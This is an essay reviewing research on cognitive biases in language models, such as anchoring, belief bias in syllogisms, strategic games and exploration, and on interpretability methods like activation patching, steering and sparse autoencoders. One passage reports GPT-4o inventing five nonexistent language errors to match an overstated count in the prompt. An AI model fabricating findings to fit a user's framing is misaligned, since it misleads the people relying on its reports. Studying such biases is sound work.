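Ma and colleagues rely instead on changes in behaviour. If a language model combines observations with expectations, it should rely more on its expectations when the image is blurred or the prompt contains a longer history. They made five such changes to the input in three tasks, adding a point for each shift in the predicted direction and subtracting one for each shift the other way. On a scale from −15 to 15, GPT-5 Mini scored 11.9 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite 0.7. This is better evidence than the fit alone, but one of the five changes was an instruction to behave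 like a Bayesian observer, so part of the score may reflect the model following that instruction.

### A filter for two pieces of news

The experiment in *Bridging Expectation Signals* used a Kalman filter for economic forecasts. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 each played a household or the head of a company that expected growth of 3%. They then received two pieces of news, a rise or fall of 5% in their own income or company's performance and a rise or fall of 5% in the national economy. With 30 answers for each combination, this made 720 forecasts. The fitted equation was

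new forecast = a × 3 + b × own news + c × national news + d × own news × national news.

In a rational filter, a, b and c should add up to 1 and d should be 0. For GPT-4o in the role of a household, the estimates were a = 0.48, b = 0.65, c = 0.54 and d = −0.02, so a, b and c add up to 1.67. The study interprets the low a as discounting of the earlier expectation, and the negative d as interference between the two pieces of news.

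This comparison included no recovery test and no rival candidate, only the rational filter as a special case. For each language model and role, the equation fits four coefficients to four scenario averages, so it can match any averages perfectly. The earlier expectation was always 3%, so the coefficient *a* is just the average forecast divided by 3%. GPT-4o's average household forecast was 1.43%, so its *a* was 0.48. A forecaster who fully trusted the 3% but was generally pessimistic would produce the same number. Researchers would have to vary the earlier expectation to distinguish discounting it from general pessimism.

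The rational benchmark is questionable too. The study fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 1,000 examples from a rational filter with weights of 0.4 on the earlier expectation, 0.4 on own news and 0.2 on national news. Acting as a household, the tuned model then gave average forecasts of 6%, 4% and 2% in three of the four scenarios, where the filter gives 4.2%, 2.2% and 0.2%. The model's forecasts equal the full earlier expectation of 3% plus 0.4 of the own news and 0.2 of the national news. The study counts this as a remaining bias, but adding the news is reasonable if "5%" means a surprise on top of what the household already expected. In that case, the weights need not sum to 1.

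### Strategy against an opponent

Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, compared people and language models in two games that reward players for anticipating an opponent. In the first, an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. Every player took the employee's role against a computer program for 150 rounds. The data came from 67 people and at least 49 runs for each combination of language model and prompt.

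Three of the candidate models learn from experience. Reward learning tracks only which action has been rewarded. "Fictitious play" estimates how often the opponent makes each choice and picks the best reply. "Influence play" also accounts for how the player's own actions will affect the opponent. The fourth candidate, a fixed mixture of the two actions, doesn't learn. Sohail and colleagues compared the four models by leave-one-out prediction.

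Influence play fit people and GPT-5 best. Reward learning fit GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek's chat model best, and no learning candidate fit Gemini 2.0 Flash better than the fixed mixture. When the prompt had the language model predict the opponent's move first, fictitious play fit DeepSeek best, and influence play fit GPT-4.1 and Gemini best. The prompt caused part of that change, because predicting the opponent is the first step in fictitious play.

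Sohail and colleagues then simulated the game with each winning candidate and compared its behaviour with the real data. Influence play, the winner for people, reproduced their rates of working and switching and their average payoff. Reward learning, the winner for DeepSeek, worked in 66% of simulated rounds, while DeepSeek itself worked in 1.4%. A candidate can predict the next choice well when it has the real record of earlier choices, especially if the language model nearly always repeats itself. In a simulation, the candidate has to generate that record, and its small errors accumulate.

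DeepSeek's data also show why scores from different data sets aren't comparable. Reward learning scored 708 on DeepSeek's choices, and influence play scored 12,236 on people's. The first score is lower mainly because DeepSeek's choices hardly varied, not because reward learning explains them better.

In the second game, a version of rock-paper-scissors, the opponents reasoned at three different depths. A cognitive model in which the player revises its estimate of the opponent's depth after every round scored best for people and for DeepSeek with an ordinary prompt. For GPT-5, a simpler theory-of-mind model scored best. The two models fitted GPT-5's choices about equally well before the complexity penalty, so the penalty decided the result. Parameter recovery was good to excellent for the winning models, which supports their parameter estimates if those models are correct, but it doesn't test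 whether the procedure can distinguish them from their rivals.

### How data from language models differ from human data

Thirty runs of a language model are repeated answers from one network, unlike answers from thirty different people. More runs make a BIC lead larger but don't show that the result holds for another wording or another language model. With identical prompts and a sampling temperature of zero, extra runs are nearly identical. Marks and Vollberg gave each run a different set of gambles, which makes the runs more informative. They also calculated margins of error by resampling whole runs, and they limit their conclusions to the tested models, prompts and settings.

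The similarity between runs also weakens a common check in human research, which tests whether people with different fitted parameters differ in behavior as the candidate model predicts. In the inspection game, people with a higher weight on influence switched more often and earned more, as expected. Sohail and colleagues found much weaker links between parameters and behavior in language models because the runs barely differed.

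The temperature also changes the apparent noise. If a language model answers with a single token and has a 73% chance of gambling at a temperature of 1, that chance rises to 88% at 0.5. The fitted consistency parameter would double, although the network and the question are the same. For models that reason first, the effect is harder to predict because the temperature affects every token of the reasoning. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* that, in one test, a card game with uncertain rewards, five language models all chose more consistently than 120 people. The sampling settings could account for some of that difference. The study also fitted only one candidate formula per task, so its other comparisons, such as the finding that most of the language models were more averse to losses than people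 were, assume that the same formula describes people and machines.

When researchers have access to a language model's logits, they can calculate the probability of each answer from a single prompt instead of estimating it from many sampled answers. Suppose one candidate predicts a 70% chance of gambling, another predicts 60%, and the first is right. It would take about 140 sampled answers for the first to build up an average lead of 6 points, whereas the logits give the probability directly. Many commercial models don't provide logits, and for a reasoning model the probability depends on the particular chain of thought that came before the answer.

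The true process may still be missing from the list of candidates. This is a problem in human research too, but it is worse with language models because they may use procedures that no psychologist has described. A flexible statistical method can show how much the candidates leave unexplained. Ma and colleagues used a random forest to predict how Llama 4 Maverick combined text and images. It did better than all of their simple weighted averages, so those formulas missed some regular pattern in the answers. It also helps to add simple rules to the list, such as repeating the last choice, picking the first option or refusing every tie. A psychological explanation that predicts the answers no better than those rules has little support, even if it does much better than other psychological explanations.

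## Does locating a bias inside the network explain it?

By fitting formulas to a model's answers, researchers can only rank the procedures they thought to include. Researchers with access to the network can also search it for the parts that carry a bias from the prompt to the answer. Anchoring, the pull of a number on a later estimate, suits this kind of search because researchers can insert, remove or replace the few tokens that cause it.

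In the classic experiment, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1974, a wheel stopped at 10 or 65. Participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, gives the median estimates as 25% after 10 and 45% after 65. Psychologists summarise such results with the anchoring index:

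index = (estimate after high number − estimate after low number) / (high number − low number).

The index here is 20/55, or 0.36. An index of 0 means the numbers had no influence on the estimates, and an index of 1 means the estimates moved as far as the numbers did.

### Four explanations of the pull

The oldest explanation is that people start from the number and adjust it until the result seems plausible, but stop too early. The psychologists Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler proposed another explanation, that comparing the answer with the number brings to mind facts that fit the number. Someone who considers whether the percentage is above 65 may think of a long list of African countries, and those facts raise the estimate. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) describes this second explanation.

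People may also take the number as a hint, which is often sensible. Collins's *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?* gives the example of a buyer who bases an offer for a four-bedroom house on the price of the three-bedroom house next door. Unlike a number from a spun wheel, that price contains information about what the house is worth. Finally, a language model may copy a recent token, since continuing a text often means repeating something from it.

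| Explanation | What should change the pull | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|
| Too little adjustment | More reasoning weakens it | Between the number and a sensible estimate |
| Matching facts | A "higher or lower?" question strengthens it | Any value that the retrieved facts support |
| Hint | A random source removes it, a reliable source strengthens it | A compromise that depends on how much the model knows |
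| Copying | The source makes no difference | The number itself |

### Evidence from answers alone

Some models do repeat the number exactly. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, Yang (2026) asked six models to find the language errors in 123 short passages. One prompt overstated the number of errors by two and another understated it by two. GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated the overstated count in 93 to 100% of their answers. Without a count in the prompt, GPT-5.4 reported 7.3 errors too many on average, but with the overstated count it reported exactly two too many every time. If it had started from the overstated count and adjusted too little, its average should have fallen between two and 7.3 too many.

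In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found only one on its own. When the prompt said there were six, it listed that one and invented five more. But the prompt stated the count as a fact, so the models may have been following an instruction. Two Gemini models changed their counts by only 0.1 to 0.2 errors when the stated count changed by four.

Other experiments also used numbers that a model could reasonably trust. Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, found that stronger GPT models followed high and low hints consistently, but some of those hints were expert opinions. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), seven of eight models gave lower scores when the prompt contained an anchored earlier assessment. That prompt differed from the control in more than the number, so the drop may not be due to anchoring alone.

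How strongly a model anchors can depend heavily on what it already knows. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Its median anchoring index was exactly 0 on general-knowledge questions. On questions about invented quantities, the median was 0.95, or 1.01 when the prompt named the experiment. Bose points out that relying on the anchor may be rational here, because the model had no other information about an invented quantity. To separate bias from sensible use of a hint, researchers would need questions about which the model has partial knowledge.

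Confidence has a similar effect. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) cites earlier research by two of its authors in which confident models resisted anchors even when the models' own answers were wrong, and unsure models followed anchors even when their own answers were right. The hint explanation predicts this, since a hint is more useful to someone who is unsure, but copying predicts it too. Suppose copying always adds 2 to the logit of the option that matches the anchor. If the model's preferred answer leads that option by 1, the matching option's chance in a choice between the two rises from 27% to 73%. If the lead is 5, the chance rises only from 0.7% to 4.7%. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would have to check whether the amount added to the logit grows with uncertainty.

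Huang and colleagues compared the effect of numbers in a "higher or lower?" question with that of irrelevant numbers, such as the number of notifications on a phone. They counted a question as anchored if the shift in the model's answer was statistically significant and large enough. GPT-4o was anchored on 36.7% of comparison questions and 12.8% of those with irrelevant numbers. For Qwen3-235B, which reasoned before answering, the figures were 33.3% and 5.0%. The matching-facts explanation predicts this gap, but so does the hint explanation, because asking whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords suggests that 2,500 is a plausible figure. The two rates also come from different measures, as the one for irrelevant numbers counts any large change in the answer, including a change away from the number.

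The same experiments give the adjustment explanation mixed support. Reasoning models were anchored least often overall, but asking two smaller models to think carefully helped neither. A longer instruction, which asked for independent criteria before a second answer, cut Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's overall anchoring rate from 34.7% to 24.7% but left Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's at about 40%.

### Patching activations

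Activation patching tests whether a component of the network carries an effect. Researchers run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as the presence of an anchor, and store the activations. They then run one prompt again, replacing one component's activations with those from the other prompt. If the answer changes, that component carries some of the difference.

For anchoring, Owusu and colleagues measured the answer by

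m = logit of the correct option − logit of the option that matches the anchor.

Suppose m is 3 in the control prompt and 1 in the anchored prompt. If researchers copy one attention head's activations from the control run into the anchored run and m rises to 1.4, that head accounts for 0.4 points of the 2-point gap.

Testing every component this way requires a separate run for each, which is slow for a large network. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the gradient, which is the rate at which m changes with each activation. If an activation is 2 in the control run and 5 in the anchored run, and the gradient is −0.2, the estimated effect of the anchor through that activation is (5 − 2) × (−0.2), or −0.6. This estimate assumes that m changes linearly with the activation, which it may not, so a more accurate version averages the gradient over several points between the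 two prompts.

Researchers can apply the method to whole components or to the connections between them. An attention head sends its output to many later components, and that output may carry information about both the anchor and the question. Replacing the whole output changes what all of those components receive, while replacing one connection changes what only one of them receives. The highest-ranked components or connections form a circuit.

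To test a circuit, Owusu and colleagues ran the control prompt, left the circuit's activations alone and replaced all the others with activations from the anchored run. The circuit's faithfulness is the share of the gap that it recovers:

faithfulness = (m with the circuit − m anchored) / (m control − m anchored).

If m is 3 in the control prompt, 1 in the anchored prompt and 2.8 with the circuit, the faithfulness is 1.8/2, or 90%.

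### The anchoring circuits

Owusu and colleagues used 100 factual questions with nine numerical options each, including the correct answer and a low and a high anchor. One question had a correct answer of 27 days and anchors of 15 and 49. Before asking the question, they told the model that a slot machine had shown one of the anchors. In the control prompt, they replaced the anchor with a string of Xs of the same token length. They averaged the results over different orders of the options because models can be biased towards a particular letter or position.

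They tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of two 2024 models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows how far the average estimate moved, as a percentage of the range between the lowest and highest options. It also shows how well circuits of components and circuits of connections recovered the gap, using the more accurate form of attribution patching for both.

| Model | Anchor | Shift in estimate | Recovery score, components | Recovery score, connections | Faithfulness with 5% of connections |
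|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen base | Low | −11.2% | 0.705 | 0.971 | 0.917 |
| Qwen base | High | +13.4% | 0.657 | 0.965 | 0.998 |
| Qwen instruct | Low | −14.1% | 0.650 | 0.962 | 0.890 |
| Qwen instruct | High | +20.2% | 0.627 | 0.966 | 1.066 |
| Llama base | Low | −3.5% | 0.714 | 0.936 | 0.678 |
| Llama base | High | +4.2% | 0.626 | 0.971 | 0.856 |
| Llama instruct | Low | −6.3% | 0.657 | 0.915 | 0.408 |
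| Llama instruct | High | +2.3% | 0.602 | 0.953 | 0.864 |

On a question with options from 15 to 49 days, the largest shift (20.2%) is about 7 days and the smallest is less than one day.

The recovery score is the area under a curve that plots faithfulness against circuit size, from nothing to the whole network. So a score of 0.95 doesn't mean that one small circuit recovers 95% of the gap. A ranking that recovered nothing with 5% of the connections but everything with 10% would still score 0.925 on the circuit sizes in this experiment. Random sets of connections scored about 0.25 to 0.33. The last column better shows how concentrated the effect is, and this varies a lot. In the base version of Qwen, 5% of the connections recover almost the whole gap, while in the instruction-tuned Llama they recover only 41% of it for low anchors.

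Owusu and colleagues conclude that anchoring depends more on pathways between components than on isolated "biased" components. The scores only partly support this, because circuits of connections were also more faithful than circuits of components in earlier research on other tasks. The advantage may come from the finer unit of analysis rather than from anything specific to anchoring.

The quantity m is also an imperfect measure of the bias itself. For high anchors, the change in m correlated with the shift in the estimate at 0.73 and 0.75 in the two base models, but at only 0.18 in the instruction-tuned Llama. A circuit that faithfully recovers m in that model may therefore have little to do with how far its estimates move.

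### Shared pathways and what they might compute

Low and high anchors push the estimate in opposite directions but seem to act through much the same parts of the network. Within each model, the effect was distributed across layers almost identically for the two (correlation above 0.99). The top 5% of connections for low anchors included 66 to 71% of the top 5% for high anchors, compared with the 5% expected by chance. Circuits ranked on one kind of anchor worked almost as well on the other, with recovery scores of 0.933 to 0.981.

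The shared circuit makes it unlikely that each model has one mechanism for raising estimates and a separate one for lowering them. It is also weak evidence against the matching-facts explanation. Under that explanation, a low and a high number should lead the model to retrieve different facts, but the same connections might retrieve both sets. Copying the number and taking it as a hint both require a route that carries it forward whatever its size, and the shared circuit could be that route in either case.

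Part of the overlap may come from the control prompt. Both comparisons compare a number with a string of Xs, so any connection that responds to the presence of a number, whatever its value, could appear in both circuits. Comparing the low-anchor prompt with the high-anchor prompt would remove this source of overlap.

In the whole network, only 4 to 5% of connections run between attention heads and feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately. In the top 5% circuits, the share was 18 to 31%. Pure copying should mostly need attention heads, since they move information between tokens, so the higher share suggests that the network does more with the number than copy it. However, the feed-forward blocks may only help the network recognise the number.

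The anchor always appears among the experiment's answer options, which makes copying easy. A model could match the number in the slot-machine sentence to the same number in the list and favour its letter, without estimating anything. If researchers left the anchor out of the options, the model would have no matching number to pick, but the other explanations would still predict higher probabilities for values near the anchor.

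Changing the number of options complicates all four explanations. With only two options, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's answers moved away from the anchor, by 10.5% of the range for low anchors and 42.1% for high ones. A circuit for the nine-option version may therefore not explain the model's behavior with other numbers of options. Perhaps the model treats an irrelevant number as a decoy when it has few options.

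Instruction tuning left the effect in roughly the same layers but changed some of the most important connections. The base and tuned versions shared 64 to 66% of their top connections, almost as many as low and high anchors shared within a model. Yet some circuits transferred poorly between versions. For low anchors in the base version of Qwen, the top 5% of connections from that version recovered 92% of the gap, but the top 5% from the tuned version recovered only 29%. Two circuits can therefore share most of their connections and still work quite differently, so researchers need to test a circuit's function again after further training.

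### Two other ways to trace the anchor

Huang and colleagues used a different kind of patching on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with ten questions on which the model had shown anchoring. They ran each prompt normally, then added random noise to the model's representation of important words, including the anchor, and restored the original activations one place at a time. A place mattered if restoring it moved the next-token probabilities back towards those of the normal run.

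The anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" mattered only in the first half of the network's 32 layers, and somewhat less than the subject of the question did. Huang and colleagues therefore describe anchoring as shallow. Owusu and colleagues also found the effect concentrated in the earlier layers of Llama, but in the middle and later layers of Qwen, so anchoring doesn't occur at the same depth in every model.

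"Shallow" may also be misleading. Once attention heads have copied the number to later positions in the text, restoring the anchor's own position has little effect, even if the network is still using the number elsewhere. The result may show when the network reads the number rather than when the number changes the estimate. The method also measures how much each word contributes to the whole answer rather than isolating the bias, because the normal run contains the anchor and there is no anchor-free answer to compare it with.

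The model's own reply to the "higher or lower?" question barely affected its later estimate. This counts against the idea that the model first commits to "lower" and then chooses a number to match. The matching-facts explanation remains possible, since the question alone could lead the model to retrieve those facts.

Valencia-Clavijo analyzed the prompt instead of the network. He divided it into four parts (the scene, the comparison, the request for an estimate and the anchor) and calculated the probability of every answer from 0% to 100% with each of the 16 possible combinations of parts. The anchor's contribution to an answer is the average change in that answer's log-probability when the anchor is added to each combination of the other parts. Economists and political scientists call this average the Banzhaf value and use it to measure a voter's power.

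In six small models from 2024 or earlier, high anchors mostly raised the average estimate, typically by about 7 percentage points. The anchor's contribution didn't always rise with the estimate. In GPT-Neo-125M, estimates usually went up while the anchor's average contribution went down.

That mismatch can occur because the two measures capture different things. Valencia-Clavijo averaged the anchor's contribution over all 101 answers. If a high anchor doubled the probability of every answer on the list, the average contribution would rise but the relative probabilities, and so the estimate, would stay the same. If it raised the log-probabilities of high answers and lowered those of low answers by the same amount, the estimate would rise but the average contribution wouldn't change. Comparing the contributions to high and low answers would be more useful, but it would show only that the anchor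 influenced the answer, which all four explanations assume.

### Telling a hint from a copy

The most direct test keeps the number the same and changes how much it deserves to be trusted. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, provides a suitable design for current models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each question comes with a high anchor (1.5 times the true value) and a low one (the true value divided by 1.5). In one version the anchor comes from an unrelated random-number generator, and in the other from a reliable reference source. Jhang calculates the anchoring index with logarithms, so that equal ratios count equally, and defines

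source selectivity = index for the reliable source − index for the random source.

Suppose the true value is 100 and the anchors are 150 and 67. If a model estimates 105 and 95 when the source is random, its index is 0.12. If it estimates 130 and 77 when the source is reliable, its index is 0.65, so its selectivity is 0.53. If the model simply copies, both sources should pull its estimates equally, giving a selectivity of 0. A model that uses the number only as a hint should have an index of 0 for the random source and a positive one for the reliable source. The questions have to be ones the model can't answer confidently without an anchor, because a model that already has the right answer can reasonably ignore both sources.

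The example falls between these predictions, and real models may well do the same. The small pull from the random source could come from copying, or the model could be treating the number as a hint and failing to discount it fully. In most text, a number just before a question is relevant to it, so a model might learn to give such numbers some weight whatever their source.

With an open model, researchers could use patching. They would first locate the anchoring circuit, then run two prompts that contain the same number but attribute it to different sources, one reliable and one random. They would then replace the circuit's activations in the random-source prompt with those from the reliable-source prompt. If the circuit only copies the number, the swap should make little difference, because the number is the same in both prompts. If the circuit carries the number already weighted by its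 credibility, the swap should move the model's answer closer to the number.

Suppose the number moves the estimate by 10% of the range when the source is random and by 40% when it is reliable. A shift of 35% after the swap would mean that most of the judgement about the source passes through the circuit, which would support the hint explanation. If the shift stayed at 10%, the circuit would probably be passing on only the number, while another part of the network determines how much it affects the estimate. Researchers should also swap activations between two random sources, such as a slot machine and a die, since this shouldn't change the shift unless the swap itself disturbs the model.

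## Can an internal representation confirm an explanation?

Activation patching can show where a bias passes through a network, but not what the activations there represent. Some researchers therefore search the activations for a concept, such as truth, and test whether the model's use of that concept explains the bias. Syllogisms, arguments with two premises and a conclusion, suit this approach well.

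A syllogism is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. "All canines are cats. All canines are dogs. Therefore, some dogs are cats" is valid, as long as canines exist, although its conclusion is false. "No dogs are cats. No canines are cats. Therefore, some dogs are canines" is invalid, although its conclusion is true. People often reject arguments like the first and accept arguments like the second, an error that psychologists call belief bias. In language models, researchers usually call it a content effect, because the subject of the argument changes a judgement that should depend only on the argument's form.

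A model might make this error because it falls back on belief when the logic is too hard. It might generally tend to answer "valid", and so accept invalid arguments. Or it might partly confuse whether a conclusion follows with whether it is true.

| Explanation | Where the errors fall | On easy syllogisms | Inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling back on belief | Where belief and logic conflict | Little or no bias | Separate representations of validity and truth |
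| Tendency to answer "valid" | Invalid arguments, whatever the conclusion | Same tendency | "Valid" resembles other positive answers |
| Confusing validity with truth | Where belief and logic conflict | Bias remains | Similar representations of validity and truth |

### The size of the content effect

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, tested ten open models from the Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families. They assembled 1,280 syllogisms from all 64 possible combinations of premises and ten sets of related terms, such as "labradors, dogs, canines". Half of the conclusions were true and half were false. The prompt explained what "valid" meant and asked for a one-word answer. These are the accuracies of Qwen2.5-32B on the syllogisms set aside for testing:

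| | True conclusion | False conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 100% | 60.92% |
| Invalid argument | 67.50% | 98.04% |

A believable conclusion raised accuracy on valid arguments by 39.08 percentage points, and an unbelievable one raised accuracy on invalid arguments by 30.54 points. The content effect is the average of these two differences, 34.8 points or 0.348. A content effect of 0 means believability makes no difference, and 1 means it fully determines the answers.

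A general tendency to answer "valid" can't produce this pattern. It would raise accuracy on both kinds of valid argument and lower it on both kinds of invalid argument, leaving the content effect near zero. Qwen didn't have such a tendency either, since it answered "valid" about 49% of the time when the four groups count equally.

When Bertolazzi and colleagues asked the model to reason step by step, its content effect fell to 0.096. Across all ten models, the range fell from 0.063 to 0.418 without step-by-step reasoning to −0.006 to 0.147 with it. The fallback explanation predicts this drop because writing out the steps makes the logic easier. But the confusion explanation can also account for it if checking the premises one by one lets the model avoid a confused overall judgement.

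The bias seems to be small in stronger models. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested 14 models and found that accuracy was 10.81 points higher on average when logic agreed with belief. The gap was under 2 points in the best models and as large as 46.9 points in the weaker ones.

### The direction of a concept

To find out how the models represented validity, Bertolazzi and colleagues recorded the activations at the last token before the answer. In each layer, they averaged the activations from the prompts that the model had answered with "valid" and subtracted the average from those it had answered with "invalid". The result is a direction that points from "invalid" to "valid". They found a direction for truth in the same way, by asking the model whether single statements such as "All evergreens are pines" were true.

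Suppose a layer had only two activations, with averages of (3, 1) for "valid" and (1, 0) for "invalid". The validity direction would be (2, 1). If the averages were (2, 3) for "true" and (1, 1) for "false", the truth direction would be (1, 2). The usual measure of how closely two directions agree is cosine similarity, which here is

(2 × 1 + 1 × 2) / (√5 × √5) = 0.8.

Two directions have a similarity of 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Real layers have thousands of activations, so two random directions in them almost always have a similarity close to 0.

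In Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, the directions for validity and truth had a similarity of 0.53 to 0.64, averaged over the layers where the directions could control the answers. Validity was much less similar to two control concepts. Its similarity was 0.10 to 0.13 with whether a term is broader or narrower than another, which used the same vocabulary as the syllogisms, and −0.12 to −0.17 with whether a request is harmless. Shared words and a choice between two answers therefore don't explain the overlap between validity and truth.

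The controls are also evidence against a single direction for all positive answers, but weaker evidence, because "valid" and "true" both mean that something is right and "harmless" does not. A question about spelling, with the answers "correct" and "incorrect", would be a better control. If the direction for correct spelling also had a similarity of about 0.6 to the validity direction, the shared part would represent approval in general rather than a confusion between two concepts.

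The bias could also have created some of the similarity, because Bertolazzi and colleagues sorted the prompts by the model's answers rather than the correct ones. About two-thirds of the syllogisms that Qwen2.5-32B called valid had true conclusions, compared with roughly a third of those it called invalid. The difference between the averages would therefore contain some information about truth, whatever explains the bias. But this can't be the main reason for the similarity, because with chain of thought the answers depended much less on belief, yet the similarity did not change significantly across the ten models.

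That last result is also evidence against the confusion explanation. The bias shrank substantially while the overlap between the two directions stayed the same, which suggests that the overlap is not enough to produce the bias.

### Steering one judgement with the other

Researchers test whether a direction affects the answer by steering, which means adding the direction to the model's activations or subtracting it while the model processes a prompt. In late layers, steering with the validity direction could flip nearly all of Qwen2.5-32B's judgements of validity. Bertolazzi and colleagues then steered each task with the direction from the other task. In nine of the ten models, there was at least one layer where this flipped more than three-quarters of the answers. In the tenth, Qwen3-4B, it flipped about half.

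The effect of truth on validity fits both remaining explanations. The reverse effect is harder to reconcile with the fallback explanation, because judging whether all evergreens are pines involves no difficult logic. But neither effect is fully independent of the similarity between the two directions. If the directions are equally long and have a similarity of 0.6, adding the truth direction moves the activations 60% as far along the validity direction as adding the validity direction itself would, and vice versa. A strong enough push could therefore flip answers even if the model never mixes the concepts to that extent in normal use.

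Bertolazzi and colleagues also compared similarity with the content effect across 57 combinations of model and prompt. The content effect was 0.056 higher for each 0.1 increase in similarity, with a wide margin of error (0.010 to 0.101). It was 0.188 higher when the prompt asked for a direct answer instead of step-by-step reasoning, a difference equivalent to a 0.34 increase in similarity, approximately. The correlation supports the confusion explanation, but the 57 combinations come from only ten models. Some other difference between these models, such as the quality of their training, could affect both similarity and the content effect.

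In the final experiment, the researchers tried to remove the bias from Qwen2.5-32B. They subtracted the average activations in the truth task from those in the validity task, multiplied the result by 1.5 and added it to one layer of the model. The content effect fell from 0.348 to 0.072, which they present as further evidence for their account, but overall accuracy barely changed, from 81.62% to 82.21%. These figures imply that accuracy rose from 64% to about 79% where belief and logic conflict, and fell from 99% to about 86% where they agree. Steering seems to have spread the errors more evenly without improving the model's logical reasoning.

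The fallback explanation predicts this result. Suppose the model works out the logic 64% of the time and otherwise goes by belief. It will be right every time belief agrees with logic and 64% of the time when they conflict. If steering replaces belief with guessing, it will be right in 64% of cases plus half of the remaining 36%, or 82%. If the model instead combined logic and belief into one noisy score, removing belief should have raised accuracy to about 91%, assuming normally distributed noise. But steering may also have damaged the logic, which would lower the 91% prediction.

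Bertolazzi and colleagues report that steering raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 86.54% to 96.70%. The second figure may be a copying error, because they report the same accuracy for that model with chain of thought. If it is correct, it would mean that steering improved the model's logic.

Easy syllogisms would separate the two explanations better. Researchers could measure how hard each form is by filling it with invented words, about which the model has no beliefs. They could then look for a content effect in the forms the model always gets right.

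### Choosing before the information arrives

Limited attention could also result from timing, if a network's early layers determine its answer before later layers compute some of the relevant information. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast to Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) argues this about models playing Little Alchemy 2, a game in which players start with water, fire, earth and air and combine elements in pairs to make new ones. Only 3,452 of 259,560 possible combinations work. In 500 attempts, people found an average of 42 elements, compared with 25 for Llama-3.1-70B, 35 for GPT-4o and 177 for the reasoning model o1.

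Pan and colleagues describe two strategies. In uncertainty-driven exploration, a player tries elements they have rarely used. In empowerment, the player favours elements that open up many further combinations. "Human", for example, leads to 83 new elements and "alien" to one. People used both strategies. All the models except o1 gave empowerment almost no weight.

To find out why, Pan and colleagues examined Llama-3.1-70B with sparse autoencoders. A single activation often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that converts a layer's activations into a list of features, then rebuilds the activations from that list. It is trained to rebuild them accurately while using few features at once. As a result, most features are zero for any input, and each tends to respond to something more specific than a single activation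 does.

In every layer, they looked for the feature that best tracked each quantity. The strongest match for uncertainty was in layer 2 (a correlation of 0.73) and for the model's choice in layer 1, but the strongest match for empowerment was in layer 72 of 80 (0.55). They conclude that the model may decide before it processes empowerment.

The early match with the choice doesn't show an early decision, though. The prompt listed all previous attempts, so elements the model had used often also appeared often in the text. A feature in the first layers could register this repetition. Since the model favoured rarely used elements, such a feature would predict its choices long before the network had compared any options. The information may also be available in earlier layers than the one with the strongest match.

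Pan and colleagues then set individual features to zero. Without the empowerment feature in layer 72, the model relied on empowerment even less. They take this as evidence that the feature has a causal role, but it also undermines their account of the timing, because a change in layer 72 couldn't have affected a choice the model had already made. Without the uncertainty feature, most of the model's moves were invalid, and too few valid ones remained to analyse.

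The success of o1 fits the timing explanation, since everything a reasoning model writes passes through the early layers again. But the researchers had no access to o1's activations, and o1 differs from the other models in many other ways. A behavioural test could help: if the prompt listed how many combinations each element allows, that information would be available from the first layer. A model held back only by timing should then explore much better, while the numbers should have little effect on a model that gives empowerment little weight.

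Sparse autoencoders can also be used to map a network more broadly. In *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) sorted such features into 270 groups in Gemma2-2B, a small model. They described each group's function and could then predict, better than several simpler methods, which new texts would activate it. They also linked patterns across these groups to failures such as bias and sycophancy. But describing when a feature is active does not explain how it leads to an answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) argues that feature analysis in general describes activations in isolation and leaves out how components interact across layers.

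### When a random push works as well

Steering with a particular direction is weak evidence for an explanation if any push of the same size would have the same effect. *CogBias* compares its steering with other pushes of the same size. The benchmark covers four families of bias: errors of judgement such as anchoring, errors caused by how information is presented, social stereotypes, and response habits such as picking the first option. In Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, steering reduced the share of biased answers by 26 to 32%.

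The best layer for steering seemed to differ between families, but this was clear only in Qwen. There, steering worked best at layer 0 with a strength of 3.0 for the first two families, and at layer 10 with a strength of 0.3 to 0.4 for the other two. In Llama, the best layer was 10 or 15 for every family. The detailed search covered only three layers in each model, so these results are weak evidence about where in the network the biases arise.

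The researchers also steered the models with 100 random directions of the same length. At a strength of 1.5, the learned directions lowered the bias score, which runs from 0 to 1, by 0.116 to 0.130, and the random ones lowered it by 0.087 to 0.145. None of the eight comparisons, one for each family in each model, showed a significant difference, and in three the random directions lowered bias more. A direction learned from one family reduced bias in the other families almost as much as in its own. The researchers interpret the learned directions' small average advantage as a sign that they capture something relevant to bias, but a general disturbance to the model would explain these results at least as well.

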